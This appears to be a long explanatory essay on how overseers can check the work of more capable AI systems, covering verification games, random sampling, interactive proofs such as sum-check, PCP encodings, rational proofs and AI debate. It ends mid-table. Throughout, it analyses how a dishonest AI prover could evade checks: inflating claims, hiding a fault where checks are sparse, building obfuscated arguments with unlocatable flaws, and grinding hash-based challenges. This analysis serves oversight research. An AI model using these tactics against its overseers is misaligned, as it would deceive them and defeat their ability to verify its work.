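A false answer can't raise the average above the true total of 0.8. Claiming more coding skill makes the result look better after a mathematics test but also makes the coding test more likely, and the two effects cancel exactly.

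The same approach works with any number of parts if the producer's reward is the sum of what the parts earn. Suppose an AI claims that four components of a program are worth 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, and the overseer examines one of them, choosing each with probability equal to its share of the claimed total. If the overseer finds a false claim, the whole program scores zero. If the first component is really worth 10, an honest report earns 70. The false report earns 100 unless the overseer examines the first component, which happens 40% of the time, so it earns 60 on average. The overseer learns the value of all four components by reading one, because inflating a component's value makes the overseer more likely to read it.

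This result assumes, among other things, that the overseer carries out a check every time. Carroll and Egorov note that when the reward adds up the parts, the overseer doesn't have to commit to the checking probabilities in advance. Everyone expects the AI's report to be honest, so checking any part should only confirm it. But that also means that if checking takes even a little effort, the overseer would rather skip it, and the AI could then lie without being caught. The programmer example avoids this problem because the firm still needs a test result to know the total.

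In Carroll and Egorov's model, a false claim brings no fine, but the receiver then assumes the worst about everything. They prove that a milder penalty, in which the receiver has to believe what the check found, is enough for full learning if strength in one part never adds more to the reward when the other parts are strong than when they are weak. A reward that adds up the parts meets this condition, but some other rewards allow full learning only with the harsher penalty. The check has to be exact, and the sender has to know the truth. An AI that honestly overestimates one component by a single point scores zero if the overseer checks that component. Asking for shares penalizes small mistakes less, because they shift the estimate only a little.

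### Rewards that depend on every part

Carroll and Egorov show that full learning depends on how the sender's reward combines the parts. With two parts, the reward for seeming strong in both must be no greater than the sum of the rewards for seeming strong in each one alone. A reward that adds up the parts meets this condition, as does one with diminishing returns, but a reward equal to the weaker part does not.

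A pass or fail decision usually breaks the condition too. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 paper has an example with the same kind of two-part score, in which the listener should accept if the sum is at least 1 and the speaker gains only from acceptance. A listener who always checks the first part, and accepts if it is at least 0.5, errs one time in four. Under the best rule, the speaker chooses which part is checked and that part must score at least two thirds, but the listener still errs one time in six. In Carroll and Egorov's example, where the reward rises steadily with the total, the receiver makes no errors.

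If an overseer can check only one half of a two-part proof, it can't deter every producer from submitting a false one. The proof is worth nothing if either half is false, so a producer with one sound half gets no reward for admitting that the other is false. To deter a producer whose first half is false, the overseer would have to check the first half every time, and likewise for the second half.

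In principle, fines could make up for checking only a few steps. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and the producer knows that one of them is false. An overseer who checks 200 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one, so the producer gains on average by lying unless the fine is at least 49 times the reward for an accepted proof. With a single check, the fine would have to be 9,999 times the reward. Nobody can collect such a fine from an AI system, and a company might not agree to it.

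Carroll and Egorov take the reward as given, but an overseer who sets the AI's reward during training could also make it the sum of the credit for each sound lemma. The AI would then lose only one lemma's credit by admitting a gap. The overseer still couldn't use the proof, but would know where it fails, as long as the AI knew.

### A speaker more capable than the listener

Most of this work already assumes a speaker who plays perfectly. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001, 2004 and 2006 papers, the speakers know all the facts and always find the best message, so the results don't depend on the listener being cleverer than the speaker.

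*A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) instead considers a speaker with limited reasoning ability. The listener can't check anything, but announces a set of conditions that the speaker's answers have to meet. In the paper's example, a search committee wants candidates with consistent preferences between three plans, but its conditions accept only some consistent rankings. A candidate whose consistent ranking fails can see from the condition it breaks which answer to change, and passes after changing it. A candidate who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a also changes the answer that breaks a condition, but the new answers break another condition.

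Glazer and Rubinstein assume that such a candidate gives up at this point, but they note that a fully rational candidate could pass whatever the truth was. Consistency requirements of this kind therefore do not protect against an AI that can search possible answers better than the overseer who wrote the conditions.

The other rules work against a capable speaker only if the speaker cannot forge facts or predict a random check, and the listener correctly reads whatever the speaker shows. A more capable producer may not need to break the rules openly if it can find an argument that looks sound but that the overseer misreads. The listener, not the speaker, must also decide what counts as a fact and how to group the facts, because a producer that divides its own program into five components can put all the doubtful code in one of them.

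Antic and Chakraborty (2022), in *Selected Facts*, a preliminary draft, show how much depends on who sets the rule for choosing facts. In their model, the sender commits to a rule for choosing which true facts to report, favourable or not, and the receiver accepts whenever the report is at least as likely to come from a good claim as from a bad one. If all claims are equally likely, the sender can always get its claim accepted when every bad claim can be paired with a different good claim that shares the required number of facts with it.

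Such a pairing exists in the five-fact case when two facts are required. For example, the sender can pair the claim with five favourable facts with the claim for which only facts 1 and 2 are favourable, and report facts 1 and 2 for both. If the sender pairs all the other claims in a similar way, every claim is accepted and the receiver errs in 16 of 32 cases. Requiring three facts prevents this, because a claim with no favourable facts doesn't match any good claim on three of them. The listener who announced the groups first made only 4 errors with two facts.

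### Random sampling

The simplest way to choose without the producer's help is to pick steps at random. If a share f of the steps is faulty, the probability that n random checks include at least one faulty step is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the steps are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one faulty step, whether the work has ten thousand steps or a million.

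If a work of 10,000 steps has only one fault, 200 random checks have a 2% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the overseer would have to check 9,500 steps. If 200 random checks find no faults, the overseer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 150 of the 10,000 steps are faulty.

This assumes that the overseer recognises a faulty step on reading it. If 60 steps have a 5% fault rate, about 3 are faulty and 57 are sound. The strong reader from earlier, who fails 90% of bad work and 10% of good, would flag 2.7 of the faulty steps and 5.7 of the sound ones. The weak reader would flag 1.8 faulty steps and 22.8 sound ones, so only 7% of the steps this reader flagged would be faulty. Some faults are also not in any one step, since a program can leave out a requirement even when every line in it is correct.

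Sampling therefore suits work made up of many separate pieces, such as a large set of translations or labelled images, where each fault does a little harm and the overseer mainly needs to know how common faults are.

Sampling can also give a producer who delivers such work repeatedly a reason to work carefully. Suppose an AI delivers batches of 20 pieces and earns 10 for each piece accepted. The strong reader examines one piece at random and accepts or rejects the whole batch on that basis. An entirely good batch passes 90% of the time and earns 180 on average, and each bad piece in it lowers that by 8. The AI therefore does better by working carefully as long as this costs no more than 8 extra per piece, the same limit as when this reader examines every piece. This works only if the AI cannot tell which piece the reader will examine, and a tenth of the entirely good batches are still rejected.

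When one fault is fatal to a long chain, the overseer can improve the odds by guessing where the fault is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it is among the 500 hardest of 10,000 steps. Using all 200 checks on those steps finds it 32% of the time, compared with 2% if the checks are spread evenly over the whole chain. But a producer who knew this would hide the fault elsewhere, and the overseer would never find it. Splitting the checks equally between the hard steps and the rest finds the fault 16% of the time if the 80% estimate is right, and about 1% of the time if a producer has hidden it among the other steps. If the producer may be hiding the fault, no way of spreading the checks guarantees more than a 2% chance of finding it. To do better, the overseer needs a proof rewritten so that one error spreads to many places, or an opponent who points to the faulty step.

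## Questioning a prover whose work cannot be followed

An overseer who can't follow an AI's work can still ask the AI questions about it. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) describes proofs in which the reader "must actively ask questions" and accepts a very small chance of believing something false. László Babai proposed a similar system the same year, in which Arthur, a king with ordinary abilities, questions Merlin, a wizard who can calculate anything but may lie.

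The questions have to be random, because a prover who knows them in advance can prepare answers that fit a false claim. If the prover has to commit to a claim first, it may get a question that no false answer fits.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points with two lines at each, but they aren't isomorphic, because you can follow lines from any point to any other in the hexagon but not in the triangles. The difference can be much harder to find in large graphs.

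A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling, which the verifier checks line by line. It is harder to show that no relabelling works. Six points have 720 relabellings and twenty points have about 2.4 billion billion, and nobody knows a kind of short written proof that works for every pair of graphs. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave an interactive proof in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991). Each round goes as follows:

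1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin, and rejects the claim if they disagree.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always answer correctly by comparing the shuffled graph with both originals. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even an all-powerful prover can only guess. The verifier therefore never has to compare the two graphs, and its chance of accepting a false claim is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two, 1/1,024 after ten and about one in a million after twenty.

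An honest prover with a true claim always passes this protocol, and the chance that a false claim passes halves with every round because each round uses a new random test. Rereading a difficult proof doesn't give an overseer the same benefit, because someone who misunderstands a step once will probably misunderstand it again. Repetition also works when a single run is less reliable. The definition in *SumCheck* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, requires only that an honest prover succeed with a true claim at least two thirds of the time and that no prover succeed with a false one more than one third of the time. If the verifier repeats the procedure 101 times and goes with the majority, the verdict is wrong less than once in a thousand.

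The graph protocol fails if the prover can see the coin. But in 1986 Goldwasser and Sipser proved that any claim with an interactive proof that uses secret coins also has one in which the verifier tosses them openly. The prover still can't know the result of a toss before it has answered the previous question. An overseer who always asks an AI the same questions, or questions it has seen in training, loses this protection.

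### Checking a long sum

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, uses open coins. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of 0s and 1s that its variables can take. With two variables, the verifier could add the four terms directly, but the same method works for 30 variables, which give more than a billion terms.

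Take g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, and do all the arithmetic modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The four values are g(0,0) = 3, g(0,1) = 3, g(1,0) = 4 and g(1,1) = 6, so the true sum is 16. An honest prover and the verifier proceed as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 16. It adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, which gives the line 4X + 6, and sends this line.
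2. The verifier puts X = 0 and X = 1 into the line and gets 6 + 10 = 16, as claimed. It then picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5. The line's value there is 26, so the prover now has to show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 26.
3. The prover sends g(5, Y), which is 10Y + 8.
4. The verifier checks that 8 + 18 = 26 and picks another random number, say 7, where the line's value is 78. It then works out g(5,7) = 70 + 5 + 3 = 78 for itself, and accepts.

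Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 17. It can't send the true line, 4X + 6, because 6 + 10 isn't 17, so it sends 5X + 6, which passes the check because 6 + 11 = 17. The two lines meet only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, both lines give 6, and the prover can answer honestly from then on without being caught. The chance of this is 1 in 97.

If the verifier picks 5 instead, the false line gives 31 where the true value is 26, so the prover has to defend another false claim. It might send 15Y + 8, whose values at Y = 0 and Y = 1 are 8 and 23, which add up to 31. This line agrees with the true one, 10Y + 8, only at Y = 0. When the verifier picks 7, the prover's new line gives 113, which is 16 modulo 97. The verifier computes g(5,7) = 78 and rejects.

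The prover can choose where its false line crosses the true one, but it must choose before the verifier picks a number. If it chooses as well as possible, the verifier accepts its false claim with probability 1/97 + (96/97 × 1/97), or about 2.05%.

The verifier also has to check that each reply is a straight line. Two different straight lines meet at most once, but a prover who could send any curve would send one that crosses the true line almost everywhere. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the polynomial has m variables with degree at most d in each, and the verifier picks from a field of |F| numbers, the soundness error is at most

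m × d / |F|.

A prover with a false claim can pass the final check only if at least one of the m random picks lands on a point where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. Each pick has at most d such points out of |F|, so the probability of passing is at most md/|F|. In the example this bound is 2/97, slightly above the exact probability. With 30 variables and the same field it would be 30/97, which is far too high, but the verifier can use a bigger field. With a 128-bit prime the bound is less than one in 10^36.

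With 30 variables, the verifier asks 30 questions, checks a few numbers after each and evaluates the polynomial once at the end. That evaluation is essential. In an example in MIT's notes, a prover passes the checks in every round and is caught only because the verifier calculates the last value independently. The honest prover still has to add up the billion terms.

### Proving that no solution exists

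The sum-check protocol is useful because many claims that don't look like sums can be turned into them. Suppose that a set of conditions on yes-or-no variables is written as a logical formula, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Replace "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. The condition that exactly one of x and y is true becomes

(x + y − xy)(1 − xy).

This equals 1 when x and y satisfy the condition and 0 otherwise, so summing it over all combinations of x and y counts the ways to satisfy the condition. In this case there are two.

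A prover can therefore show that a formula has no satisfying assignments by proving that the sum is zero. If the formula describes the inputs that make a component crash, this proves that no input crashes it. A single crash is easy to demonstrate, but a written proof that none exist may have to cover every case. With 30 variables and 100 conditions, each a simple "or" of different variables, the degree is at most 100 in each variable. With the prime 2^61 − 1 as the modulus, the soundness error is at most 3,000 in 2^61, or about one in 770 trillion.

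Adi Shamir then extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof might have to give a reply to every possible sequence of the opponent's moves, but a verifier can settle the question by asking the prover a manageable number of random questions.

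The result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. The method goes no further than PSPACE because a computer with limited memory could go through every possible conversation in turn and work out how well the best prover would do.

According to MIT's notes, the prover in Shamir's protocol for IP = PSPACE needs at least 2^(S log S) steps to prove the result of a computation that uses S units of memory. For S = 100 that is about 10^200 steps, more than any real AI could carry out. An AI that reached the right answer by a shortcut might therefore be unable to answer the verifier's questions, and the verifier would then reject a true claim.

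### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

In the previous section, an overseer who checked 200 random steps out of 10,000 had a 2% chance of finding a lone fault. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows that the prover can rewrite a proof so that any error affects a large share of it.

A straight line shows the basic idea. Suppose a proof consists of just two numbers, 3 and 6. Instead of listing them, the prover writes down the values of the line 3 + 3X, modulo 97, for every X from 0 to 96. The two numbers are the first two entries. If the 6 should have been a 7, the correct line would be 3 + 4X, which differs from the prover's at 96 of the 97 entries, so an error in one number has spread to almost every entry. A real verifier has no correct copy to compare with, so the full construction adds entries that let the verifier test whether the rewritten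 proof is consistent with itself and with the claim.

As *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) summarizes the theorem, if a computer can check solutions to a problem in reasonable time, a prover can encode each solution so that a verifier learns something useful from three randomly chosen bits. A single test will miss some errors, but the verifier can repeat it. If each test catches a false claim half the time, 20 independent tests leave about a one in a million chance of missing it, and the verifier reads only 60 bits however long the proof is.

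The original proof has to be complete and precise enough for a computer to check. If it skips steps that a specialist would find obvious, someone has to fill them in before it can be encoded. The rewritten version is longer than the original, and in the early constructions it was far too long to use. It's also much harder for a person to read, because every entry mixes information from the whole proof.

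The prover also has to commit to the rewritten proof before it sees the questions, or it could make up each entry as the verifier asks for it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, point out that this is hard to guarantee over a network unless the verifier holds the whole proof. In Joe Kilian's solution, the prover first sends a short digital fingerprint of the proof, and the verifier checks every answer against it. This works only if the prover can't find two texts with the same fingerprint, so the guarantee no longer covers a prover with unlimited computing power.

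### Checking a computation without repeating it

An overseer could check an AI's long calculation by repeating it, but that would take as long as the original. Some results can be checked with much less work. Suppose an AI multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the result as C. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion small multiplications. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds suggested choosing a random column r of 1,000 numbers and checking whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes only three million. If the arithmetic is modulo 97, the chance of missing a wrong result is at most 1 in 97.

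*Delegating Computation*, first published in shorter form in 2008, extends the saving to many other calculations. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum treat a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications, each using only the results of the layer below. They write each layer's values as a sum over the layer below, so the sum-check protocol can turn a claim about the output into a claim about one random point in the next layer down. The prover and verifier repeat this until they reach the input, which the verifier already has.

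Suppose a calculation has about a billion operations in 40 layers. Each layer then needs a sum-check with at most 60 variables, so the verifier asks at most 2,400 questions, and each answer is three numbers. The verifier also has to read the input once. The guarantee holds however powerful the prover is, but an honest prover needs only somewhat more time than the calculation itself. This is a great improvement on Shamir's protocol and makes the method practical for some tasks. Several research groups have since built working systems.

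Goldwasser and colleagues show that the verifier's time grows with the size of the input and the number of layers, but only very slowly with the number of operations. If every step needs the result of the one before, there are as many layers as steps, so the verifier saves no time. The layers also need a regular pattern of connections with a short description. Otherwise the verifier must first study the whole calculation, which takes at least as long as doing it, and can use the results of that study only once. Later protocols cover long sequential calculations, but they rely on cryptographic assumptions.

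The arithmetic also has to be exact, which is a problem for neural networks and scientific simulations because they round their numbers. The usual solution is to convert the calculation into whole numbers. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, note that this takes a lot of computation and can change what the prover is proving. In their version, the verifier accepts answers that are close enough, but a dishonest prover can then reduce a large error a little in each round until the verifier can no longer detect it. In their result for ordinary real numbers, the smallest error that the verifier can rule out grows exponentially with the polynomial's number of variables times its degree, so the arithmetic may have to be much more precise than usual.

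These conversations convince only the person who picked the random numbers. Somebody who reads the transcript later can't tell whether the picks were random or whether the prover knew them in advance, which matters to an overseer who approves work on behalf of others. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for a conversation. The prover puts each of its messages through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random, and uses the output as the verifier's next pick. Anyone can then check the result. But a dishonest prover can privately try false messages until it gets a pick that lets it pass, and in a field of 97 numbers it would soon succeed. The soundness error therefore has to be extremely small.

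An overseer could use delegated computation to confirm that an AI ran the tests it reports, or that a simulation produced a particular figure. This check would not show that the tests cover the right cases or that the simulation describes the real system.

### Paying the prover for a true answer

The methods so far work against any prover, whatever its goals. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) instead assumes that Merlin wants to be paid as much as possible and will lie only if lying pays more. Arthur can then get an answer with a single message.

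Arthur has a formula with n yes-or-no variables and wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfy it. Merlin reports a number y. Arthur picks one assignment at random, tests whether it satisfies the formula, and pays Merlin according to the result. He treats p = y/2ⁿ as Merlin's forecast of the probability that a random assignment will satisfy the formula, and uses Brier's rule, which is a way of paying forecasters that rewards honesty. Azar and Micali's payments range from 0 to 2. Halving them doesn't affect the incentives, and gives

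- 1 − (1 − p)² if the assignment satisfies the formula,
- 1 − p² if it doesn't.

If q is the true share of satisfying assignments, Merlin's average pay is

q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Merlin can affect only the last term, which is zero when p = q and reduces his pay otherwise. He therefore earns most by reporting the exact number. The table shows his pay when n = 3 and three of the eight assignments satisfy the formula.

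| Merlin's report | Pay if the tested assignment satisfies | Pay if it does not | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 3 (true) | 0.609 | 0.859 | 0.766 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |

Carroll and Egorov's firm learned two skills from one test in a similar way, but Arthur learns the exact total of 2ⁿ cases after looking at one of them. The sum-check protocol would need n rounds for this. Azar and Micali prove that, with many rounds, paying the prover does not expand the range of problems that can be proved, since rational proofs then cover exactly PSPACE, as ordinary interactive proofs do. The advantage of rational proofs is that they need fewer rounds.

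But Arthur doesn't verify anything. If Merlin miscounts, or has some other reason to lie, Arthur believes the wrong number and can't find out. His only protection is that Merlin loses money for a wrong answer, and for small errors the loss is tiny. If Merlin's count is off by one assignment, p differs from q by 1/2ⁿ, so Merlin loses 2^(−2n) on average. For n = 10 that is about a millionth of the maximum pay, and for n = 30 about a billionth of a billionth.

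The model ignores the time and computing power that a real prover would need for Merlin's calculations. With 30 variables, an exact count may require checking more than a billion assignments. A prover could instead test 1,000 at random and report the share that satisfied the formula. On average, this would reduce its pay by q(1 − q)/1,000, which is never more than 0.025% of the maximum. If an exact count costs more than that, the estimate is the better choice.

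An estimate may be enough for the overseer, but sometimes a single assignment matters. Suppose again that the satisfying assignments are the inputs that crash a program, and that exactly one of the billion assignments is satisfying. The prover loses almost nothing by reporting zero, but the overseer then relies on a program that one input can crash.

Arthur could raise the pay, but the maximum would have to be about a million dollars at n = 10, and a billion billion dollars at n = 30, for an error of one assignment to cost Merlin a dollar. An AI's reward during training is only a number, so the overseer can multiply it without spending more. But the reward also depends on which assignment the overseer happens to test, and multiplying it magnifies this random variation by the same factor. At n = 10, a training process would need roughly a million trials to tell the true count from one that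 is off by one, while counting directly requires testing only 1,024 assignments.

Asking several questions makes this worse. Merlin might give a wrong answer early on, at a small loss, if it leads to better-paid questions later. To prevent this, Azar and Micali make the later payments add up to less than the smallest loss from a wrong answer now. If that loss is a millionth of the payment, the second answer earns about a millionth as much as the first, and the third a millionth of that.

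Azar and Micali note that the prover needn't care about money, because their results hold for any process that gives whichever answer maximizes the reward. Training an AI on rewards is an attempt to produce such a process, but the AI may end up with other aims. Even a slight gain to the AI from having a flawed program accepted can outweigh a penalty of a millionth. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) extends the approach to several paid provers but keeps the assumption that a prover lies only to increase its payment.

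### True, but not why

An overseer who questions a prover in these ways may become almost certain that a claim is true without learning why. In the graph protocol, the verifier already knows the right answer to every question it asks, so it learns only that the graphs are different. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which are designed so that the verifier learns nothing except that the assertion is true. The sum-check protocol wasn't designed to hide anything, but lines such as 4X + 6 don't explain much about why the claim is true.

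Such a proof is not much use to an engineer who has to modify a program, and a failed check doesn't help much with repairs either. In the sum-check example, the verifier learned that the prover's answers were inconsistent with g, but not what the correct sum was or where the prover's original calculation went wrong.

The claim also needs an exact definition. Before a prover can prove that a program is safe, the overseer has to write down what "safe" means. If the definition covers crashes but not wrong answers, the proof won't cover wrong answers either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such a definition is often unavailable for AI systems because the standard is what people would judge to be good, citing the example of an AI that drafts a law or a contract.

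In the sum-check protocol, a human judgement can't simply take the place of g. The original sum used only x = 0 and x = 1, but the verifier could ask about x = 5 because g is a formula with a value there. If x = 1 means that a contract includes a certain clause and x = 0 means that it doesn't, a person can judge both versions, but no contract corresponds to x = 5. Computer scientists have shown that the problem goes beyond this protocol, since IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are both false for computations that can consult a judge whose answers follow no known formula.

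Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) emphasize in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a classical verifier also carries out every check perfectly, which people don't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have two provers argue against each other, which keeps the human judge but requires very few human judgements.

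## Using rival AIs to find the step worth reading

An overseer who questions a single prover has to devise every question alone. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving that job to a second AI. One AI defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a person decides who won. The person never reads the whole argument, because the two AIs narrow their dispute round by round to one step that the person can check.

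### One path through the argument

Suppose a prover claims that 7, 4, 9, 2, 6, 5, 8 and 3 add up to 45, when the true total is 44. In each round the prover states the running total halfway through the disputed stretch, and the opponent picks the half that contains the mistake. In the tree below, "22 → 45" means the running total goes from 22 to 45 over those numbers.

```
0 → 45   (all eight numbers)
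├── 0 → 22    (numbers 1 to 4)      nobody opens this
└── 22 → 45   (numbers 5 to 8)      the opponent picks this half
    ├── 22 → 34   (numbers 5 and 6)     the opponent picks this half
    │   ├── 22 → 28   (add 6)               nobody opens this
    │   └── 28 → 34   (add 5)               the judge checks: 28 + 5 = 33
    └── 34 → 45   (numbers 7 and 8)     nobody opens this
```

The judge does only one of the eight additions and rejects the claim. If the prover had lied about the first midpoint, the opponent would have picked the first half instead. A prover with a true total can state true midpoints throughout, so the last addition is correct whichever halves the opponent picks, and the prover wins. Each round halves the number of disputed steps, so three rounds are enough for eight steps and twenty for a million.

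Debates in ordinary language narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, a call to a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the live system runs.

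Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended debate as a way to train AIs. If honest debaters win more often, rewarding the winner teaches honesty. They proved that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example, the opponent could pick the correct half only because it had worked out every running total.

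### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges. The debaters argued about physics problems involving an iceberg, a ball on a string and a circular train track. The judges were crowd workers, many of whom were inattentive in the early experiments. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and missed at least one easy physics question, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

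At first, dishonest debaters dodged questions or made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. The researchers then made both sides state explicit claims and objections. They also let a debater question one of the opponent's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. With AI debaters, a saved copy of the opponent could answer instead.

These rules didn't stop dishonest debaters from using obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each claim again,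 using a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and each looks 99.9% likely to be true.

An argument might have 1,000 steps that each look 99.9% sure. If errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are sound is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Suppose the opponent has found that the conclusion is false, perhaps by checking the result another way, but can't tell which step is wrong. It can then only pick a step at random. If there is one flaw, the judge finds the chosen step sound 999 times out of 1,000, and the prover wins. A principal who was 70% confident in the argument before the debate should be 70.02% confident after the prover wins.

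The opponent could tell the judge that there must be a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say this about a sound argument, and the judge would see almost the same debate. In both cases, one side vouches for a complicated argument, the other says that some step is probably wrong, and the steps the judge checks turn out fine. A judge who always believes the objection rejects every long argument, including the sound ones.

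The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Two of them had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater on one of the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Experts often know an answer from experience, and an explicit argument that a layperson could check may be much longer than the reasoning that convinced them.

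Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has found. A quick calculation can show that a number has factors without finding them. If 91 were prime, for example, 2^90 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. A dishonest debater can claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but nobody can say which without finding a factor.

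Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to cause trouble, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust arguments that depend on it. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the physics arguments, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

Researchers concluded that an overseer can trust a long argument only if checking steps at random would find a flaw if there were one. The argument must be either short enough for that or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong.

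### Writing the whole argument out

In their 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the prover can write out its argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent then points to one step and the earlier steps it depends on, and the judge checks only that one step. In this setup, both debaters can predict human judgements well enough to check every step themselves, so at least one of them can locate any flaw.

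For an argument of T steps, the honest debater does about T log T steps of work, or roughly 20 million for a million-step argument. That is enough to win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The method covers any question a person could settle by following a written procedure, even if some steps call for human judgement. It also covers problems where the AI proposes a solution and justifies it, as long as a person with enough time could check the justification.

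People disagree, so the paper also has a version in which the prover predicts how they will answer. In its example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because its methods are flawed. The prover says 75% of people would agree that the study has the flaw. If the opponent disputes this, the judge polls people and compares the result with the prover's figure.

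This works only if small errors in the predictions barely affect the conclusion. For example, a few wrong answers barely change the average of many yes-or-no answers, but a single wrong answer changes whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number K. If every prediction is off by at most some small amount, the chance of reaching a given conclusion changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K². Even when K is 1, the published formula calls for about 20 million judgements of the one disputed step. The theorem shows only that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so the procedure is far from practical.

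Writing everything out can also be too much work for the prover. An AI may reach its answer through shortcuts it learned in training, and a version that a person could follow may be far longer. Suppose its own argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. Instead of writing a million steps, the AI could write its own 1,000 and explain only the one that the opponent disputes, for a total of 2,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the same paper, explains why this fails. The prover can now include steps that neither debater can evaluate, so an opponent who knows that one of them is wrong again can't say which.

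The post suggests letting the opponent test whether the prover can solve the kind of problem it claims to have solved. In the factoring case, the opponent could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of the prover about the factors of the product. The opponent knows the answer because it chose the primes, and the prover can't answer unless it can factor. But the post also gives problems, based on cryptographic hash functions, for which nobody can construct such test questions. In a later comment, the researchers said they didn't know how to make this protocol work.

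### Betting on the subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. The opponent, now called the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to show that one of those estimates is wrong. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
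2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the claim into subclaims, and a fixed rule determines whether the claim holds given the answers to them.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities, put through the rule, gives a verdict on the claim. The verdict counts as 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. If it differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
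5. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses the difference between the person's verdict and the estimator's probability.

The prover also gets a small opening reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the human verdict at the end counts most.

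Suppose six of nine studies support a drug, and the claim is that most of them do. Each study is a subclaim that a person can judge, and ρ is 3. The weights are then 1/9 for the opening payment, 1/3 for the comparison in step 4, and 1 for the human verdict. The table shows what an honest prover earns on average against three estimators.

| Estimator | Opening payment | Comparison in step 4 | Human verdict | Total |
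|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Gives the claim 20%, then is honest about the studies | 0.022 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.289 |
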